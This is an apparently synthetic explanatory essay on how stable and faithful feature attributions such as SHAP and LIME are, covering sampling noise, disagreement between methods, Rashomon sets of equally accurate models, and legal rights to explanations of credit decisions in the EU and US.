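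TreeSHAP doesn't sample subsets of features, because it uses the structure of the trees to calculate the sum over every subset. Its path-dependent version uses no background data, and its interventional version always gives the same scores for the same background records. A lender with a gradient boosting model can therefore make its explanations repeatable, although a different draw of background records would still change the interventional scores.

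LIME's artificial records are random, so a new set gives slightly different coefficients. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much explanations vary between runs for a random forest that predicts income from 12 features. For each of 120 people, Patel reran LIME with 5,000 artificial records and Kernel SHAP with 1,500 sampled subsets. The rank correlation between two runs is 1 if they put the features in the same order, and its median was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP. The top three features typically stayed the same. The Kernel SHAP reruns apparently changed the subsets but kept the same 40 background records, which would make them look more stable than runs that draw new background records.

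Patel also used this variation as a baseline for judging the effect of grouping ages into ranges. Grouping changed age's SHAP score by more than rerunning did in all six versions tested, but it did so for LIME's coefficient in only two. Without this comparison, the other four changes in LIME's coefficient would have looked like effects of the grouping.

Averaging many LIME runs would reduce the noise but not the error from fitting a straight line to a curved model. In Patel's test, LIME's linear formula typically accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the forest's output near each person.

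### Small errors and near-ties

Small errors matter most when several features have almost the same score. Suppose two runs give these contributions to an applicant's predicted risk of default:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| Income | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Loan amount | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| Savings | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Loan length | 0.048 | 0.051 |
| Years at address | 0.047 | 0.052 |

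No score changes by more than half a percentage point of risk between the runs, yet the two top-three lists have no features in common. The Euclidean distance between the runs (the square root of the sum of squared differences) is about 0.008, less than 3% of the total of 0.297.

When two features have nearly equal scores, ranking them reliably can take many more samples. Suppose their exact scores are 0.050 and 0.048, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.005. About 39% of runs would then rank them in the wrong order. If the error comes from using only 100 background records, using 400 would lower this to 29%, and reaching 5% would take about 3,400. If the exact scores were 0.050 and 0.030 instead, 100 records would give the wrong order only about 0.2% of the time.

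### How often the top reasons change

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, call it explanation multiplicity when repeating the same procedure produces materially different explanations of the same decision. They used separate random seeds for training the model and for explaining it, so they could vary one and hold the other fixed. The main tests covered five model types (decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network) and four datasets:

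- German Credit, with 988 loan applicants and 16 features
- Diabetes, with 392 patients and 8 features
- ACS Income, with 45,960 people and 8 features
- Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers and 10 features.

They explained each test case five times, usually with 100 background records, and compared all ten pairs of runs. On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanation more than rerunning SHAP did, but on the two large ones, rerunning SHAP changed it more.

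With the model fixed, the numerical distance between runs almost never exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues had set, but differences in the rankings often exceeded the threshold for rankings. When the team drew the background records at random, the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data, had the highest rates of change in the top three features, with changes in 24% of pairs on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. With more elaborate ways of choosing the records, the rate on Give Me Some Credit reached 65%.

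The contrast is partly due to the thresholds, which come from simulations of random explanations. For German Credit, the formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.13, some 16 times the distance between the two runs in the table above. The ranking threshold is much stricter. It uses the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the share of all listed features that appear on both lists. Replacing one feature in a top-three list gives a distance of 0.5, and the threshold for German Credit was 0.298, so any replacement counted as a difference. The ranking result still matters because applicants see a short list of reasons.

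The top-ranked feature sometimes changed between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs for the FT-Transformer had different top features 42.9% of the time. On German Credit and Diabetes, the feature with the highest average score ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

Kernel SHAP could evaluate every subset of features on all the datasets except German Credit, so the disagreement between runs on the other three must come from the background records. In effect, each run calculated exact scores against a different group of 100 people.

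One German Credit applicant had a predicted 94% chance of being a bad risk, and each of the five runs gave a different top-three list. The loan amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth, and the number of existing credits from second to eleventh. No feature made the top three in more than three runs. This applicant is an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four runs.

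Confident predictions generally had more stable explanations, but not always. For several model types on Give Me Some Credit, explanations varied more when the predicted risk was below 10% or above 90% than when it was between 40% and 60%. This is probably because only 6.7% of these borrowers got into serious difficulty. If the average predicted risk is 7% and a borrower's is 3%, the SHAP scores must add up to −4 percentage points, which often leaves several tiny scores close together. Most such borrowers would get the loan, so the high rates on this dataset may overstate the problem for people who are refused.

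### When different methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

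The team turned these criteria into six measures. For example, one explanation might rank income, missed payments and savings as its top three features, in that order, while another ranks missed payments first, income second and savings third, and gives savings the opposite sign.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features on both lists | 1 |
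| Rank agreement | Share also in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order, from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

The same two lists can thus count as in full agreement or in none.

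Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Sampling noise can't explain much of this, because the team used all 128 subsets of the features for Kernel SHAP and increased the other methods' samples until the scores stabilized. Disagreement was worse for a model that sorts news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images, the result depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole segments, but 0.001 between two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels.

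Some of this disagreement follows from the methods' definitions. In the earlier example of the lender with a points system, the refused applicant had an income of £40,000, two missed payments and four years at the address. For each feature, the gradient is the number of points per unit, and gradient × input multiplies that number by the feature's value.

| | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients from zero | SHAP against all applicants |
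|---|---|---|---|
| Income (in £1,000s) | +1 | +40 | +5 |
| Missed payments | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Years at address | +1 | +4 | −1 |

All the scores are exact, but the columns differ on which feature is most important and on the sign of the score for years at the address. For a linear model, the two methods within each of the first two columns give identical scores. In practice, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within these two pairs and much weaker agreement between them.

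Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They are right about the columns above. But Kernel SHAP and interventional TreeSHAP estimate the same quantity when they explain the same model with the same background records, so if they disagree, at least one estimate is wrong.

Practitioners don't seem to have a good way of choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from industry, pairs of explanations selected for strong disagreement. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky, because a correct explanation of a flawed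 model may well look wrong. Of the 14 participants who said they encountered disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This could reduce some confusion for users, but the agreement would then be weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the model was trained to produce it.

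### A reliability index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a single scale for stability, the Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Here Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after a small change. The index has separate versions for noise added to the inputs, added redundant features, model updates, data shifts and single steps along a time series. A score of 1 means the explanation didn't change.

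The index depends heavily on the choice of distance. With Euclidean distance, the two runs in the near-tie example would score 0.99, although their top-three lists don't overlap. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect 1 whatever the model does, and they call reliability necessary but not sufficient. Some versions of reliability aren't even necessary, because a faithful explanation should change if a small change in the input makes the model behave differently.

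Their benchmark results are also hard to rely on. In the main comparison, random scores drifted less over time than SHAP scores did on all three datasets. One of the drifts reported for SHAP is also negative, which is impossible for an average distance.

### What more sampling can fix

Fixing the random seed is the simplest way to get the same explanation twice, but it hides how much the explanation depends on which background records were drawn. Using all the training data as background would remove that dependence, but for the Give Me Some Credit dataset it would take about 37 million model evaluations per person instead of about 100,000. Hwang and colleagues tried backgrounds of up to 1,600 records and found that disagreement didn't fall with every increase in size.

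Averaging several runs is much like enlarging the background. If Kernel SHAP covers every subset, averaging five runs that each use 100 background records gives exactly the same scores as one run with all 500. Separate runs also show how much the ranking varies. On Give Me Some Credit, one set of runs took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds per person, so a lender could do several runs before sending a refusal letter.

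In tests by Hwang and colleagues, summarising the training data with cluster centres made the runs agree much better with each other, but often on a different answer than the full training data gave. For decision trees on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those based on the full data by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples of 100 records.

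*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) proposes sampling until the top features are settled at a chosen error rate. Its algorithms devote more computation to the features that matter most. But sampling cannot settle an exact tie, and close ties can require a lot of computation, as the calculation with 3,400 records showed.

Reporting the tie is often better. Zhu and colleagues suggest grouping features into tiers, such as stating that two features rank above a third without ordering those two. Their intervals cover uncertainty about the values in a tree's leaves, but tiers also suit sampling noise. Scores should be compared within each run, because a draw of background records that raises one score may also raise the other. For the applicant with the 94% risk, an honest summary would be that several factors contributed about equally.

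None of these remedies affects the choice of value function. More sampling can make the intervals around Model A's interventional and conditional scores as narrow as the lender likes, but the two explanations will still differ on whether x2 played a part.

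## Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Retraining a model can change its explanation even when the explanation method is exact, because the new model may rely on different features. If both models predict equally well, accuracy is no reason to prefer one model's feature ranking over the other's.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman described this problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events. One of his examples was a linear regression that uses five of 30 features, which can be chosen in 142,506 ways. Usually, many of the resulting formulas fit the data almost as well as the best one, but they differ in which features appear to matter.

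The Rashomon set makes this idea precise. Choose a class of models F (such as all decision trees of depth 4 or less), a measure of average error L and a small margin ε. If f* is the best model in the class, the set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

The error over the whole population is unknown, so researchers estimate it on held-out records. They usually can't list every model in the class either, so they train many and keep the good ones. For example, in *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), Spieker, Betten and colleagues trained models to predict a car's actions from traffic scenes and kept those with at least 95% of the best model's performance. All 100 of their boosted tree models qualified, but only 32 of their 116 neural networks did. This method misses any good models that the training procedure doesn't produce.

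Models A, B and C from earlier, which output x1, x2 and their average, can belong to the same Rashomon set. Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.95, and the true outcome is Model C's score plus random noise with variance 1. Model C then has a mean squared error of 1, the lowest possible, while Models A and B each have 1.025. A Rashomon set that allows errors up to 0.025 above the lowest includes all three models, along with every other weighted average of x1 and x2.

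### The range of reliance among good models

In *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (2019), Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting how much a feature's importance varies across the Rashomon set of good models. They defined a model's reliance on a feature as its error after shuffling that feature, divided by its original error. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest reliance in the set.

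| Model | Error | Error after shuffling x1 | Reliance on x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.025 | 2.975 | 2.90 |
| B | 1.025 | 1.025 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.50 |

With the margin of 0.025, the range for x1 runs from 1.00 to 2.90, and the range for x2 is the same by symmetry. The bank could therefore predict about equally well without x1 (the low end), although a good model may still depend on it heavily (the high end).

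The range can also help us understand a model that outsiders cannot inspect. If the smallest reliance is well above 1, every good model in the class uses the feature. Fisher and colleagues applied this to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The range was 1.00 to 1.56 for race and sex together, and 1.77 to 3.61 for the other features, such as age and prior offences. So every good model relied on the other features, but at least one did not rely on race and sex. These results apply to COMPAS only if it resembles some model in the class and performs about as well. The measure also relies on shuffling, so predictions for impossible records can distort it.

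A single unusual model can set either end of the range of importance scores. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Jon Donnelly and colleagues (2023) therefore measure how common each level of importance is. They resample the data many times, find all the good models for each resample (in their case, small decision trees) and calculate the feature's importance in every one. For any value k, the distribution gives the share of good models in which the feature's importance is at most k, averaged over the resamples. If income's importance is at most 0.1 in 80% of the good trees for one resample and 60% for another, the average for these two is 70%.

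Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has, and resampling keeps the result from depending too much on a few unusual records. Donnelly and colleagues used the method to look for genes that predict the amount of HIV in patients, and found one that nobody had studied in connection with the virus. But a share of models is not a probability that the feature matters, because two trees that make nearly identical predictions count as two models. The result therefore depends partly on how many ways the model class can express the same rule.

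### Why no single ranking fits every good model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of features can't have all three of these properties if good models disagree about the order:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness property of SHAP scores.)

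To prove this, suppose one good model scores x1 above x2 and another scores x2 above x1, as Models A and B do. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say x1 above x2. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models. But a ranking that is faithful to Model B has to put x2 above x1, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts x2 first instead, the same argument works with Model A.

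This proof doesn't depend on SHAP, on correlation or even on the models being accurate. It nearly restates its own assumption, since one list can't match two models that rely on features differently. Its practical importance depends on how often good models differ in this way.

Caraker and colleagues give a condition under which equally accurate models must disagree about which of two features matters more. The features must be interchangeable in the data, so that swapping their columns would leave all the statistical relationships unchanged. If a model scores two such features differently, swapping their roles in the model produces another with the same average error and the opposite ranking. If the training procedure is random and treats the features alike, each order comes up half the time, so any fixed order is wrong for half the models.

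Real features are rarely exactly interchangeable. If one is more useful than the other, the swapped model predicts worse and may fall outside the margin.

Conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the problem. In the earlier calculation, it brought the scores for x1 and x2 closer together but still ranked the two features in opposite orders for Models A and B.

### What the results for particular models assume

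Caraker and colleagues checked their work in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The core theorem assumes only that two models disagree. Their results for particular kinds of model require further axioms. Lean can verify that these results follow from the axioms, but not that real software satisfies them.

For gradient boosting, the axioms assume that when two features have correlation ρ, whichever one the first tree splits on first also gets more of the later splits, because it has already accounted for most of what the other could add. Under these axioms, if importance is proportional to the number of splits, the first feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, a ratio that grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

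The table compares this formula with the ratio of split counts that Caraker and colleagues measured in XGBoost on simulated data.

| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The formula overstates the imbalance several times over when correlations are high. Caraker and colleagues describe it as an order-of-magnitude prediction and add a correction factor that fits one-split trees reasonably well. In trees of depth 3, the ratio barely changes with the correlation.

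They assume that lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest, so the ratio of the kept feature's score to a dropped one's is infinite. In random forests, the trees train independently, so the splits spread evenly across correlated features and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. The argument for forests is informal, and the team didn't test either result in experiments. Even a ratio close to 1 wouldn't make the ranking stable, since two nearly equal scores can easily swap order.

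### How often rankings flip

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP score and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. A pair's flip rate is the share of the 20 models that rank the two features in the less common order, so it can't exceed 50%. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning at least three of the 20 models.

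By this criterion, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Part of this increase is automatic, because a single unstable pair makes a dataset count as unstable and datasets with more features have many more pairs. The survey didn't measure how often the most important feature changes, although the paper's introduction describes the 68% that way. The unstable pair could be near the bottom of the ranking.

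Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative lower bound because the survey had low statistical power. A pair with a true flip rate of 10% would have at least three dissenting models only 32% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% about 60% of the time. But the survey could also overstate the prevalence, because stable pairs can reach three dissenters by chance. A pair with a true rate of 5%, which shouldn't count as unstable, does so 7.5% of the time. In a dataset with 30 such pairs, at least one would do so about 90% of the time if the pairs were independent.

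A correlated pair is unstable only if the two features are also similarly important. In breast tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped 48% of the time over 50 models. Two other measurements with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance flipped only 2% of the time. In Lending Club data on 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. For example, a borrower's age correlates strongly with the length of their credit history, but age was about three times as important.

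On the tumour data, 162 of the 435 pairs of features had flip rates above 10% when each model had its own split into training and test records. The number fell to 102 when all the models shared the same split. The remaining flips came from the boosting program's use of a random sample of records for each tree. When this sampling was turned off, all 50 models gave identical rankings.

Neural networks were less stable, with 380 of the 435 pairs above 10%. Noise in the explainer accounted for little of this. When the team kept one network and redrew only the 50 background records for Kernel SHAP, 47 pairs exceeded 10%.

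Explanations of individual decisions can change too. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model produced the explanation.

### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training about 25 models, averaging each feature's global SHAP score across them, and reporting a tie when the order of features remains unclear. The resulting ranking is more stable but can be incomplete.

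The number of models needed depends on how far apart two features are. Let Δ be the average gap between their scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap from one retraining to the next. If the gaps follow a bell curve, an average over M models puts the features in the wrong order with probability

Φ(−Δ√M/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To get this below 5%, M has to be at least 2.71 × σ²/Δ².

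Averaging across 25 models reduced the flip rate to below 1% in one simulation and from 16–19% to 3–4% in another. In the second simulation, repeating the explanation on resampled data for a single model made almost no difference, because it doesn't address the differences between models.

The perimeter and area of a tumour are much harder to separate, since the gap between their scores is only about 0.15 standard deviations. Separating them would take about 120 models, according to the formula. The measured flip rate was 44.8% for single models, 45.2% for averages of 10 and 29.8% for averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues also report 0% for averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 would have used the same models and given the same result.

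Two features are reported as tied when the average gap between them doesn't differ from zero by more than chance would explain. A tie means that there isn't enough evidence to order the features, not that there is evidence they matter equally. With more models, the test can detect a smaller gap and the tie can disappear.

Gabriel Laberge and colleagues (2023) take a stricter approach in *Partial Order in Chaos*, keeping only the statements that hold for every good model. This avoids treating a majority view as unanimous, but near-duplicate features can leave very few such statements. Suppose Models A and B each also gave a small weight to a third feature. It would rank above x2 in Model A and above x1 in Model B. Neither x1 nor x2 could then be ranked above the third feature in the consensus, even though every good model must use at least one of them. Scoring x1 and x2 as a group would solve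 this.

### Which models go into the average

An average also depends on which models the analyst trains. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, studied this with 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. There was one model for each combination of 100 data splits and 100 regularisation strengths, which set how heavily training penalises large coefficients. This type of regression has only one best solution for a given split and strength, so random seeds do not affect the result.

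Average accuracy was 98.4%, and strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but different genes ranked highest in each. With LIME, the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for the strongly regularised models and in none for the weakly regularised ones. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits for the strongly regularised models and 87 for the weakly regularised ones.

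Bensmail then simulated 50 analysts who each tried ten regularisation strengths on ten splits, averaged the 100 explanations and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the reports. When the same analysts used two different ranges of strengths, average accuracy differed by only 0.06 percentage points. But after they set aside 25 genes that mattered at every strength, the lists of ten leading candidates from the two ranges shared an average of only 2.4 genes. A biologist would therefore have followed up mostly different genes depending on the range of strengths, which papers often barely mention.

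The averaged lists also didn't describe any single model that went into them. On average, the closest model's top 50 contained 41 of the 50 reported genes. In 43 of the 50 reports, the list combined genes typical of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any of its 100 models did.

The mismatch was worse when Bensmail reconstructed a published search for biomarkers and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The top 50 genes in the closest refit included 23 of the 50 in the averaged list, and no gene on that list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. Bensmail averaged signed scores in the simulations, so if a gene raises predictions in some models and lowers them in others, its scores can cancel out. Caraker and colleagues average absolute scores, which avoids this but hides the disagreement about direction.

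The source of randomness also matters. For *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks. They varied only the starting weights in one pool, only the order of the training records in another, and only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, in a third. In a fourth pool, they varied all three. They compared the top features of pairs of networks that made the same prediction for the same case.

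On three tabular datasets, networks generally agreed least about the top features when their starting weights differed. An analyst who varied only the order of the records would get more consistent explanations and could wrongly conclude that the feature ranking was stable. On two image datasets, the choice of what to vary made less difference.

The size of the Rashomon set also does not indicate how much its members disagree. On recordings of spoken letters, for example, networks with different starting weights had an average accuracy of 86.2% with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, while networks with varied dropout averaged 86.3% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Fewer of the networks with different starting weights were therefore close to the best one in accuracy, but the ones that were close tended to disagree more in both their predictions and their top features.

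Apicella and colleagues suggest reporting an average attribution together with its spread across models, or with how often each feature ranks at the top. This would show disagreement among the models in the collection, but not what a different range of settings would have produced.

### What the theorem means for fairness audits

Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to audits that use SHAP to look for proxies for protected traits. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lending model relies more on income or on postcode, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. If the two features are strongly correlated and equally important on average, postcode ranks above income in about half of all retrained models. Two auditors examining separately trained models would then reach opposite conclusions half the time.

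With three such proxies, they calculate that an audit of one model has only a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three comparisons right, assuming the comparisons are independent. It isn't clear what "right" means here. If postcode and income are equally important on average, there is no correct ranking for the training procedure as a whole, but there may well be one for the audited model, and a faithful attribution would give that ranking every time.

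The theorem is therefore a serious objection to using an audit of one model to certify a training procedure or next year's retrained model. It doesn't show that the audit is wrong about the model the auditor examined. If Model A relies on postcode and its retrained replacement relies on income, an auditor who examines Model A and reports postcode and another who examines the replacement and reports income can both be correct.

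### The model that decided and the models that could have

One view is that other equally accurate models are irrelevant to explaining a particular decision. If the bank refused an applicant using Model A, the low score is due to x1, the income on the tax return, and not to x2, the pay into the bank account. Retraining might have produced Model B, but that wouldn't change what Model A computed. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP can be correct for each model and that the ranking for one fixed model is reproducible. On this view, an explanation should be able to change after retraining, because the model has changed.

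Averaging the scores for Models A and B can misrepresent the decision because it gives x1 and x2 equal credit. An applicant might then spend time correcting an error in x2 that had no effect on the refusal. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender whose models disagree about income and debt-to-income ratio could tell the applicant that the two are jointly the main risk factors. If the model in use relied only on income, that statement would be wrong about the debt-to-income ratio. I think the attribution for the model that made the decision is the better explanation here, provided it is faithful.

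The opposite view is stronger when people use the explanation to learn about the world. If chance in training determined whether the bank got Model A or Model B, Model A's ranking is no evidence that tax returns predict repayment better than bank statements. A biologist choosing genes to study has the same problem and should check which features other good models rely on. Even if they all relied on the same feature, that would show only that the feature helps prediction. In the earlier subscription example, reported bugs helped predict renewal without causing it.

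An applicant may also have reason to care about the other models, because they might have decided differently. In the tests by Apicella and colleagues, for up to about half of the images in one dataset, at least two of the good networks disagreed about what the image showed. Similarly, an applicant close to the bank's cut-off could fail under Model A and pass under Model B. Model A's attribution would correctly explain the refusal, but it wouldn't show that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

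A lender could avoid part of this conflict by making decisions with the average prediction of many models. Interventional SHAP is linear, so if all the models use the same background data, averaging their signed scores for an applicant gives exactly the scores for the combined model that made the decision. For Models A and B, the average of (−1, 0) and (0, −1) is (−0.5, −0.5), which is the correct explanation of Model C. Retraining with new random seeds would change both the decisions and the reasons much less, but the lender would have to train, test and run all of the models, and the result would still depend on the settings it chose.

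## Legal rights to an explanation

Companies in the European Union may have to tell people how software reached a decision about them, and lenders in the United States must give reasons for refusing credit. None of the EU or federal US rules described here mentions SHAP or any other attribution method, so whether a list of attribution scores is enough depends on each law's wording.

### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

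Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

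The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 of the preamble but in neither article. Lawyers therefore argued for years about whether people had a right to know why a company had refused them, or only how its system worked in general.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). According to the judgment, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

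The statement about equal weights explains very little, even if it is true. When a formula weights two features equally, one of them can still account for nearly all of a person's low score if that person is unusual on that feature and typical on the other.

In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that CK was entitled to more information from Dun & Bradstreet. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing new. CK went back to court, and the judges asked an expert what the company owed her. The expert listed the data about her that the company had used, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers,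 so that she could check the company's answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result.

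The right concerns the individual result as well as the general system. Paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, refers to using a person's data to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile".

Trade secrets don't automatically justify refusing the request. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

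An attribution can meet part of the Court's standard. The words "actually applied" call for a faithful account of the model that made the decision. Interventional SHAP fits this better than conditional SHAP, which can assign a nonzero attribution to a feature the model never used.

A list of scores doesn't describe the whole procedure, since it leaves out the cut-off, for example. It also can't reliably show how different data would have affected the result. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for flexible models, a SHAP score may not even show whether a small rise in income would raise or lower the output. To follow the Court's suggestion, a company has to rerun the model with different data and report the result.

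### The AI Act's right, and when it starts

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system, must give people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in a decision and of the decision's main elements (official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*). The right applies only when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act and significantly affects the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud.

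Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that aren't fully automated, such as a loan officer's refusal of an application after seeing the model's score. Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the same right, so many fully automated refusals should fall under the GDPR instead.

When a person makes the final decision, attributions explain only the model's contribution to it. If a loan officer refused an application because of something the applicant said in an interview, even exact SHAP scores would give the wrong reasons. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively, though the article's text doesn't set that requirement.

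Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, but it has no practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 86 and the general start date unchanged, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Until then, no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk, so applicants cannot use Article 86 to get an explanation. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) gave national governments the same interpretation when the postponement was still a proposal. It should still hold, because the final law postpones the same sections.

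Some applicants may have to wait longer, because under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means a bank could keep an old scoring system and never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86. It isn't clear whether routine retraining would count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. The GDPR applies throughout.

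### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Lenders usually do this in a letter called an adverse action notice.

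*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), collects the main requirements. A notice must state the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may list only factors in that system and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender must give the true reason even if its connection with credit risk looks odd, as with the age of the applicant's car, but doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

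These rules require explanations to be faithful but not to include advice, so a notice can be lawful even if the applicant can't change any of the factors it lists. Still, helping people improve their credit is one of the purposes the circular mentions, along with discouraging discrimination and letting people correct mistakes in the information a lender used.

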